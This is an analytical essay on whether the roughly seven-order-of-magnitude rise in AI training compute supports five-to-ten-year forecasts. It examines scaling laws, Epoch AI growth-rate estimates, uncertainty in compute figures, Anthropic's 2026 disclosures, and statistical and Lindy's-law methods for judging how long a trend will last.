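# Does seven orders of magnitude of growth in AI training compute justify forecasts five to ten years ahead?

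## What exactly is being claimed, and what would it take to be true?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The training compute of the largest language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has grown roughly ten-million-fold since the late 2010s, and over the same years those models have become far more capable. People who forecast AI five or ten years ahead often start from this history. They reason that a trend that has lasted through so much growth will probably last through some more.

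Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, took 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹). Training GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took nearly an octillion (10²⁷), more than fifty million times as many. Both numbers are estimates because the large companies do not publish the details of their training runs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so seven orders are a factor of ten million, and the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra is about 7.7 orders of magnitude.

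### Loss and capability

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

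A model's loss is its average error on this task. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. Its perplexity, the same quantity on another scale, would be 10. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data.

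Loss only indirectly reflects what a user would notice, so researchers also measure what models can do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

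### Three records behind one phrase

When someone says that the trend has held for seven orders of magnitude, they may mean that compute has grown over time, that loss has fallen as compute has increased, or that capability has grown over time. These are separate trends that support different conclusions.

How many orders of magnitude training compute has grown over time depends on where the record begins. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth of about 5× a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in total, which is four orders. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, starts in 2010 and counts twelve, from 10¹⁴ FLOP to more than 10²⁶. A record of about seven orders in language models has to start before 2020, when their compute was growing faster. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* explains that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of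 other kinds only around the middle of 2020, and that their growth then slowed to about 5× a year. Bhatia's series from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra averages about 9× a year. So compute did grow by seven orders, but not all of that growth happened at the rate forecasters now project.

The number seven may well come from the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, on how loss changes with compute. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on portions of a single collection of web text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text not used in training. The best loss at each level of compute followed a smooth curve, on which every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The paper reports some trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, and a relation between loss and compute that holds over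 eight. It found no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end, but notes that it must eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

The runs that used the full web text collection were done within about fifteen months, since the collection includes links posted up to October 2018 and the paper came out in January 2020. The seven orders of magnitude are therefore the difference between small and large runs, made by one team with much the same methods, and not growth over time. The result is good evidence about how loss responds to compute, but no evidence that anyone will go on buying more compute or that a trend over calendar time will persist. The experiment's compute range also overlaps with that of Bhatia's series by only about two orders of magnitude. By the paper's own formula, its largest model would have used roughly 10²¹ FLOP on the standard training schedule, whereas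 Bhatia's series runs from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁷.

The record of capability over time is shorter than "seven orders of magnitude" suggests. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to startup founders, cites METR's finding that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months. From 2019 to 2025, that makes about ten doublings, or three orders of magnitude in task length. Growth in the ECI is hard to express in orders of magnitude because its highest score has risen by a steady number of points, 14 a year by Epoch AI's figures, since the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024. The claim that capability has followed its trend for seven orders must therefore mean that capability rose while compute rose by seven orders. That is a weaker claim, because two things can rise together for a while without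 being linked.

### Who makes the argument

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to making the general argument. In the 2025 talk, Kaplan showed the old loss curves and argued that a pattern that has held over such a wide range is "probably going to continue to be true" well beyond it. Later, answering a question about how AI would spread, Kaplan described scaling laws as one way of predicting the future. The first remark is about how loss changes with compute. Applying it to future dates, as the second does, requires an assumption about how much compute people will buy.

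Other versions conflate the records more openly. Suleyman writes of the growth in compute that "if this trend continues, so does progress in AI". In Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work*, a written debate between two invented characters, the Believer says that performance on benchmarks has scaled consistently for eight orders of magnitude, then discusses loss in the next sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI scaling myths* disputes what it describes as a popular view, that past trends will continue "for many more orders of magnitude". None of these writers argues that exactly seven orders of magnitude justify forecasts five to ten years ahead. It is fairer to treat that argument as one that many people use in part than to attribute all of it to any of them.

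### From orders of magnitude to years

Growth measured in orders of magnitude must be converted to a yearly rate before it can support a forecast in years. If compute multiplies by a factor *r* each year, it grows by *t* × log₁₀ *r* orders of magnitude over *t* years. Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth in training compute as 4–5× a year. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. That figure describes chip sales, not training runs, but it is a sensible slower rate to try because a single training run cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever.

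| Growth in compute per year | Orders per year | Time to grow seven orders | Five more years | Ten more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 0.7 | 10 years | 3.5 orders (about 3,000×) | 7 orders (about 10 million×) |
| 4× | 0.6 | about 12 years | 3 orders (about 1,000×) | 6 orders (about 1 million×) |
| 2.5× | 0.4 | about 18 years | 2 orders (about 100×) | 4 orders (about 10,000×) |

At 5× a year, a five-year forecast adds 3.5 orders of magnitude to the seven already recorded, and a ten-year forecast adds another seven. Starting from a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, that means about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in five years and 10³⁴ in ten. At 2.5× a year, the figures are about 10²⁹ and 10³¹. The two projections differ by a factor of 32 after five years and about a thousand after ten, so an error in the growth rate that makes a five-year forecast moderately wrong can make a ten-year forecast useless.

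Progress per year is easily confused with progress per order of magnitude of compute. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast estimated that AI gains a major new competence, such as sophisticated language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years, "or maybe one every three orders of magnitude" of compute. Those two rates agree only if compute grows tenfold a year. If it grows 5× a year, three orders of magnitude take more than four years, and at 2.5× they take seven and a half. At that slower rate, counting by compute predicts one such advance in the next decade, while counting by years predicts three.

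Forecasts may also use a different unit from the historical record. Suleyman expects another thousandfold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. That is three orders of magnitude in under three years, while growth of 5× a year would supply about two. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, could account for the remaining order. Suleyman says the compute required for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which would add slightly more than one order over that period. But the same essay elsewhere defines effective compute as the calculations a machine actually performs, which would exclude algorithmic progress. The seven orders of past growth are in training compute, and a forecast of effective compute is not interchangeable with a forecast of training compute.

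### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference from past compute to future AI needs three premises:

1. The training compute of the largest models will keep growing at about its recent rate for the next five or ten years.
2. Models will respond to compute over the new range as they did over the old one.
3. The response that researchers have measured is a good guide to whatever the forecast is about, such as the work that AI will be able to do.

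The record of compute over time is evidence about how compute grows, and the 2020 experiment is evidence about how loss responds to compute. Neither supports the last premise, because a fall in loss alone is not enough to predict which tasks a model will master.

Extrapolating capability directly against time needs no theory of compute, but the forecast can still depend on compute continuing to grow, because the past trend arose while compute was growing fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. It derives from this that the growth of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the paper finds that models would reach one-month tasks, at 80 per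 cent reliability, seven years later than a straight extrapolation of the time horizon implies. This result depends on the assumed link between compute spending and algorithmic progress, for which the paper has only limited experimental evidence.

*Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If he is right, a milder version of the same dependence holds. Intelligence rises by equal steps if those resources grow by a constant factor each year, and the steps are smaller if growth is slower. At 2.5× a year, they would be a little over half the size they are at 5×.

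The premises can fail separately, and critics dispute different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers are already near the limit of high-quality training data. This threatens the premise that more compute will keep improving models, because extra compute helps less when there is too little text to train on. The Skeptic in Patel's debate also points to a shortage of data, but adds that models which need so much text to reason so poorly are not really generalising. That objection would hold even if the loss kept falling exactly as predicted.

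The argument works only if all three premises are true. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 51 per cent chance. Rapid progress could be more likely than that, because better algorithms could improve AI a great deal even if compute stopped growing. But in that case, past growth in compute would not be what justified the forecast.

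### What counts as justified

How strong the premises must be depends on how the forecast is used. A central guess, the single figure a forecaster would name if forced to choose, only has to be better supported than the alternatives, and it can be reasonable even though it will probably be wrong. Epoch AI uses the compute record this way when it offers 4–5× a year as a baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

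A forecast range implies how often the true value will fall inside it, for example nine times in ten. To justify that figure, the forecaster needs more than the past growth rate. They also need to know how often trends of this kind change course, and how far they have usually departed from their earlier path after five years and after ten.

When a forecast is used for planning, the confidence it needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. A government deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI may need only a modest probability, if preparing takes little effort and being unprepared would do serious harm. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes a claim of about this strength, that extrapolating existing trends one to five years ahead "could get us there", meaning to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A company that borrows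 to build data centres, and can repay the loan only if growth continues, needs a much higher probability. Suleyman claims more than any of these uses requires. He writes that the talk of ultra-capable models relies on the explosion of compute continuing, then adds, "It will." Past growth cannot support that much confidence without separate evidence that the chips, power and money will be available.

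## How steadily has training compute grown?

A projection of compute has to start from a past growth rate, which depends on which models are included and when the series begins. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) has the longest series, covering 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. Most are highly cited, historically important, or better at some task than any earlier system. Epoch AI, which treats that paper as its own earlier work, had tripled the number of compute estimates by 2024 and now keeps a running figure.

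These studies plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. The table shows the 2022 paper's doubling times converted to growth per year. Its intervals are 95 per cent for Sevilla and colleagues and 90 per cent for Epoch AI.

| Models and period | Growth per year | Interval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
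| All systems, 1952–2010 (19 models) | 1.5× | 1.3–1.6× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 (72 models) | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Unusually large systems, late 2015–2022 (16 models) | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| All notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Models in the top ten at release, 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | Epoch AI, 2024 |
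| Models in the top ten at release, after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Top ten language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | Epoch AI, current |

Most of the growth rates since 2010 are between 4× and 5× a year, and Epoch AI bases its summary figure on this range. The intervals are wider for short periods. For all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 11.8×. With a range that wide, two years of data were unlikely to reveal whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

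### Where a record of seven orders begins

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Total growth up to that run depends heavily on the starting point. In the next table, the starting values for 1952 to 2016 are points on trend lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted. The value for GPT-1 comes from Bhatia, and the value for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, comes from Epoch AI.

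| Start | Compute at the start (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude up to Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952, all systems | 3 × 10⁴ | 22.2 |
| 2010, ordinary systems | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 11.9 |
| September 2015, unusually large systems | 4 × 10²¹ | 5.1 |
| 2016, all systems | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.2 |
| June 2018, GPT-1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 |
| May 2020, GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.2 |

Suleyman's figure of twelve orders of magnitude since 2010 fits this table well, and the four orders since 2020 on Epoch AI's dashboard fit it roughly. Epoch's figure describes the trend among the five largest models, which presumably began some way below GPT-3, an exceptionally large model for its time. The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of year. Since around the beginning of 2016, compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude when measured from the typical system of the day, but by only five when measured from the largest.

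For growth to equal exactly seven orders of magnitude, the series has to start at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Based on a straight line between GPT-1 and GPT-3, language models passed that level in the second half of 2018. Based on the growth rate in the 2022 paper, the typical system of any kind reached it at about the same time. The largest systems had passed it by late 2015.

Training compute grew very unevenly over the seven orders of magnitude. GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, an increase of 4.2 orders in under two years. The next 3.2 orders, from GPT-3 to Grok 4, took about five years, at a little over 4× a year. More than half of the growth therefore came before language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Only the slower growth since GPT-3 is evidence of how fast the largest training runs grow now.

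### One trend or several

Researchers have found four breaks in the series. Before 2010, compute roughly followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth became much faster around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The level of compute did not jump then, and Sevilla and colleagues get nearly the same growth rates if they put the break in 2012.

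The break in late 2015 was different because it involved only some models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and a number of later models from large companies used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the existing trend implied, while compute for ordinary systems kept growing as before. Sevilla and colleagues treat these large models as a separate trend that began higher and grew more slowly. They acknowledge that they picked out the models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that would select them, and that the apparent slowdown might be noise. If all the models belong to one trend, their data show compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months afterwards.

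Epoch AI later tested for breaks more formally. It compared four growth patterns: a constant rate, a rate that changes once, a rate change that can include a sudden jump, and continuous acceleration. It scored each pattern on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples. For all notable models since 2010, allowing the rate to change improved the score in only 42 per cent of resamples, so a constant rate describes them about as well as the other patterns do. For models in the top ten, it improved the score in every resample, and the best date for the change was around the start of 2018. For the top ten language models, it improved the score in 98 per cent of resamples, which supports the mid-2020 slowdown.

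Training compute appears to follow one trend from 2010 to 2024 for notable models, but at least two for the largest models, which are the ones that matter for a forecast about frontier AI. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers first used up the computing power already available, then needed large dedicated clusters to go beyond about 10²² FLOP.

The training compute of the largest models grew by 6.9× a year from 2010 to June 2020, and by 4.2× a year after 2018. This slowdown is easy to miss on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude, but it changes a ten-year projection by a factor of about 140. The faster rate gives 8.4 orders of magnitude of growth, and the slower one gives 6.2.

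Epoch AI also checked its summary rate of 4–5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4× a year gave 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5× gave 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The match gives only limited support to the rate, because GPT-4 was among the models Epoch AI had used to derive it. Data from before GPT-3 would have supported anything from about 3× to 7× a year.

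### The pull of the largest models

A trend fitted only to record-breaking models depends on a handful of unusual projects, so Sevilla and colleagues advise against it. They describe an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who noticed that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, and concluded that growth had stalled. In 2018, OpenAI had estimated that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Both analyses used few models and assumed a single trend.

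AlphaGo Zero is an odd point of comparison for a language model, since most of its compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data. Epoch AI leaves it and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred fit. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because they raise the level from which later growth starts. Over ten years, that difference compounds to about an order of magnitude. The growth rate depends less on how many of the largest models are counted. Epoch AI tried every definition from the single largest model to the top 20 and found fairly stable rates.

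The models trained with the most compute are not necessarily the most capable. The two groups overlapped heavily for years, so forecasters could use "frontier" for either, but doing so has become harder to justify.

### Estimating what developers do not publish

When a paper gives no figure for training compute, researchers have two main ways to estimate it. They can multiply the number of operations needed to process one piece of training data by the amount of data, or multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved. Sevilla and colleagues found that the two methods differed by up to about a factor of two on the few papers where they could apply both, and they allowed for an error of that size in their intervals. Their figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs that developers use to choose a model's settings.

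Both methods need information that the leading companies no longer release. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that most of the figures on Our World in Data's compute chart are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Half of the models are missing from the chart because nobody could estimate their compute, and the gaps are mostly at the frontier. There are almost no estimates for the leading models of the past year.

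A factor of 30 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about two years of growth at 5× a year. Random errors would add noise to the trend without changing its slope much, but a bias that grows as companies become more secretive would change the slope. If the 2020 estimates are right and those for the newest models are ten times too high, compute has grown by three orders of magnitude since 2020 instead of four, or about 3.4× a year.

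The FLOP has also become a less consistent unit of training compute. Chips can now train models on numbers stored with 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, which gives more operations per second from the same hardware but makes each operation less precise. Two runs with the same FLOP count may therefore have used quite different amounts of hardware.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The disclosure provided a partial check on public estimates, which had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training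 in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its results, so omitting that stage cannot explain the low number.

An earlier correction from Anthropic had pointed to the same error. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

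The disclosure implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If the Claude models had kept pace with growth of 5× a year since Grok 4, they would have used several times its compute. So at least some models at the frontier of capability have fallen below the compute trend, or were never on it.

The disclosure is less informative about the very largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, points out in the LessWrong discussion that it covers only "most" Claude models, which leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. This fits Anthropic's wording, but the company has not confirmed it.

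Nesov also revised an earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models. Nesov now estimates roughly a quarter as many operations but half as much hardware, mainly because of a new assumption that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers, which take the chips longer to process. For the larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, Nesov's guess fell from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

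Other companies may be closer to the old trend. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though it cannot see their data, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, low figures for Claude do not imply low figures for OpenAI, Google or xAI. But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a run, because algorithms are improving so fast. Companies could then choose whether to keep increasing the compute in their largest runs, and some might stop.

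Extending Epoch AI's projection from GPT-3 to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use, gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 4× growth a year and nearly 8 × 10²⁷ at 5×. Bhatia's estimate for Astra is below both, at just under 10²⁷, which implies growth of a little under 4× a year since GPT-3. The shortfall could be the start of a slowdown, but it could equally be an error in the estimate, since it is between two- and eightfold and errors can reach thirtyfold. A larger model without a public estimate may also exist.

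There is therefore strong evidence that the compute trend held up to 2024, and it plausibly held in 2025, when Grok 4 was close to the expected size. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that it has held in 2026, and the only developer to have released figures says outsiders' estimates had been too high. A projection from today has to start somewhere between about 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a difference of more than a year's growth at 5× a year.

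## What does the length of a record alone say about the years ahead?

A forecaster who knew nothing about chips, budgets or algorithms could still make two estimates from the compute record. They could use statistical methods to estimate how far compute will stray from its projected path while the trend lasts. They could also estimate, more crudely, how long the trend will last from its age alone.

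### How forecast errors build up

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past rates of improvement would have predicted the cost of 53 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. For training compute, with *y* as the base-10 logarithm of the compute of the largest model, the equation is:

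*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the drift, in orders of magnitude a year, and *n*ₜ is the shock in year *t*. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*, the yearly volatility.

Shocks in this random-walk model are permanent. If a bad year leaves compute half an order of magnitude low, growth resumes from the lower level. Sevilla and colleagues and Epoch AI instead fitted straight lines to the compute data. Projecting along one of those lines assumes that compute will return to it after any deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

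To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then project from the latest value. The forecast for τ years ahead is the current *y* plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong because the estimated drift is off, and because new shocks will arrive:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each new shock has variance *K*², and the shocks are independent, so their sum has variance τ*K*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* noisy changes, which gives it a variance of *K*²/*m*. Projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

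variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from new shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the drift. This second term is small when the forecast is short compared with the record, equals the first when the forecast and the record are the same length, and is larger for longer forecasts.

### An example for compute

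Suppose compute for the largest training runs has a drift of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (5×), the record has ten yearly changes, and *K* is 0.3 orders. Yearly growth would then fall between 2.5× and 10× in about two years out of three. The standard error of the projection is 0.3 × √7.5, or about 0.8 orders, after five years, and 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3 orders, after ten. The projected growth is therefore 3.5 orders over five years, give or take a factor of about 7, and 7 orders over ten years, give or take a factor of about 22.

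The volatility of 0.3 is only illustrative, since errors in the compute estimates make the true figure hard to measure. Farmer and Lafond's data offer an indirect check. They found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and fitted this relation with both a straight line and a power law. At growth of 5× a year, the power law gives a volatility of about 0.3 orders of magnitude and the straight line about 0.5. With 0.5, the standard errors rise to roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude at five years and 2.4 at ten. Both volatility figures are extrapolations well beyond the data, because the cost of the fastest-improving technology they studied, DNA sequencing, fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

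A short record also gives a poor estimate of *K*. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's *t*, which has fatter tails. With ten yearly changes, a 90% forecast range extends 1.83 standard errors to each side instead of 1.64. In the example with a volatility of 0.3, the range for compute growth would be 2.0 to 5.0 orders of magnitude in five years and 4.5 to 9.5 in ten.

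### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They estimated each technology's drift from five yearly changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts.

Errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which changes the variance to:

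*K*² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m*)(τ + τ²/*m*) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons, but they chose that value to fit the errors. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The higher value may partly be making up for something else, such as occasional changes in the drift.

The next table gives standard errors for compute, in orders of magnitude, assuming a volatility of 0.3. Six years is roughly the time since the growth of the largest language models slowed in 2020, and sixteen is the time since the deep learning era began. The figures for correlated shocks are approximate for records this short.

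| Years of record | Five years ahead, independent shocks | Five years ahead, correlated shocks | Ten years ahead, independent shocks | Ten years ahead, correlated shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A longer record reduces forecast error only up to a point. With independent shocks, even an endless record would leave a standard error of about 0.9 orders of magnitude at ten years, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data. The extra years help only if the drift has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 years for much of the sample and up to 35 for the five technologies with long enough records, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. For the largest AI models, the rate changed around 2018 or 2020,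 so the six-year row is safer to use.

The test makes trends look more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted more than 11 years ahead, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

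Training compute differs from the costs in the test because companies choose how much of it to buy. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found signs that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They note that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on past production would have been far too optimistic. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues later forecast the spread of 120 mature technologies, typically to within a factor of two even decades ahead. Growth eventually levels off in their model, so its accuracy is not evidence for extending a constant growth rate.

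Another large hindcasting study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared several formulas for predicting the cost of 62 technologies. It found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the horizon, by about 2.5 per cent a year. The logarithmic error therefore grows by more each year than it did the year before, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's formula each further year adds slightly less to the standard error. For solar electricity, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected a typical error of about a factor of two in 2020 and a factor of five in 2030.

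### Seven orders in seven years

The forecast error depends on the trend's volatility, the horizon and the number of years of data, not on how many orders of magnitude the trend has covered. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude between GPT-1 in 2018 and Grok 4 in 2025. With a volatility of 0.3, those seven yearly changes give a ten-year forecast a standard error of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. At 1.5× a year, the rate before 2010, the same growth would take forty years, and the standard error with the same volatility would be about 1.1. Slower trends also tend to be less volatile, so the real difference is probably larger.

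A fast trend covers many orders of magnitude with few observations. Growth in training compute has had about seven yearly changes in which the pattern could have failed, which is fewer than "seven orders of magnitude" may suggest. More frequent data would not help much, because the estimated drift is the total growth divided by the number of years and so depends only on the first and last values.

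Fast growth does make it safer to conclude that compute will rise. In the example, growth of seven orders of magnitude over ten years is more than five standard errors above zero. If the process behind the trend stays the same, compute will almost certainly be far higher in ten years, though nobody can say whether it will grow by five orders of magnitude or nine.

These results hold only if the drift and volatility stay constant. If the drift changes, this adds an error that grows in proportion to the time since the change. If growth fell tomorrow from 5× to 2.5× a year, the ten-year forecast would be three orders of magnitude too high. Under the formula, an error that large is more than two standard errors and should be rare. Farmer and Lafond's data contained several clear breaks, and their hindcasts show that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But that result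 is about the average technology and doesn't give the probability that a particular trend will break.

### Judging a trend by its age

Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians swapped theories about how long shows would run, offers such a probability. It holds that if something does not age biologically, its expected remaining life is proportional to how long it has already lasted.

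J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, used the Berlin Wall's age to predict how much longer it would stand. When he visited in 1969, the wall was eight years old, and he told a friend that it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the reasoning in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and applied it to the survival of the human species.

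The argument starts from the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of whatever they are observing. Let *t* now stand for its age and *T* for its total duration. The fraction of its life that has passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which is the same as saying that *t*/*T* is no more than *t*/(*t* + *s*). A number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of *x* of being no more than *x*. Therefore:

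P(lasting at least *s* more years) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

Under the formula, a trend has a one-half chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander dates rapid AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Its chance of lasting at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78 per cent, which looks reassuring.

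That figure depends on how the law is stated. Astral Codex Ten describes seven more years as both the average and the median expectation, but under this formula it is only the median. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lives. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead assumes that average future lifetime is proportional to age, and derives a power law in which the chance of survival falls faster. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of lasting *s* more years is the square of Gott's figure. A seven-year-old trend then has a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years and only a 17 per cent chance of lasting another ten. Both are versions of Lindy's law, and the trend's age alone cannot show which one applies.

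### Changing the start or the clock

Even with Gott's formula, the answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander's start date of 2019 suits AI progress in general, but Astral Codex Ten advises counting from the last time the trend changed. For the compute of the largest language models, that change came around 2020. Someone who regards the whole deep learning era as one trend would count from 2010.

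One could also measure the record's age in orders of magnitude instead of years, since people usually describe it that way. At 5× a year, five more years of growth would add 3.5 orders of magnitude, and ten would add seven. The next table compares the two measures, with rounded values for past growth.

| What counts as the record | Length so far | Chance of lasting five more years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
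| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2020, in years | 6 years | 55% | 38% |
| Since 2019, in years | 7 years | 58% | 41% |
| Since 2010, in years | 16 years | 76% | 62% |
| Since 2020, in orders | 4 orders | 53% | 36% |
| Since GPT-1, in orders | 7 orders | 67% | 50% |
| Since 2010, in orders | 12 orders | 77% | 63% |

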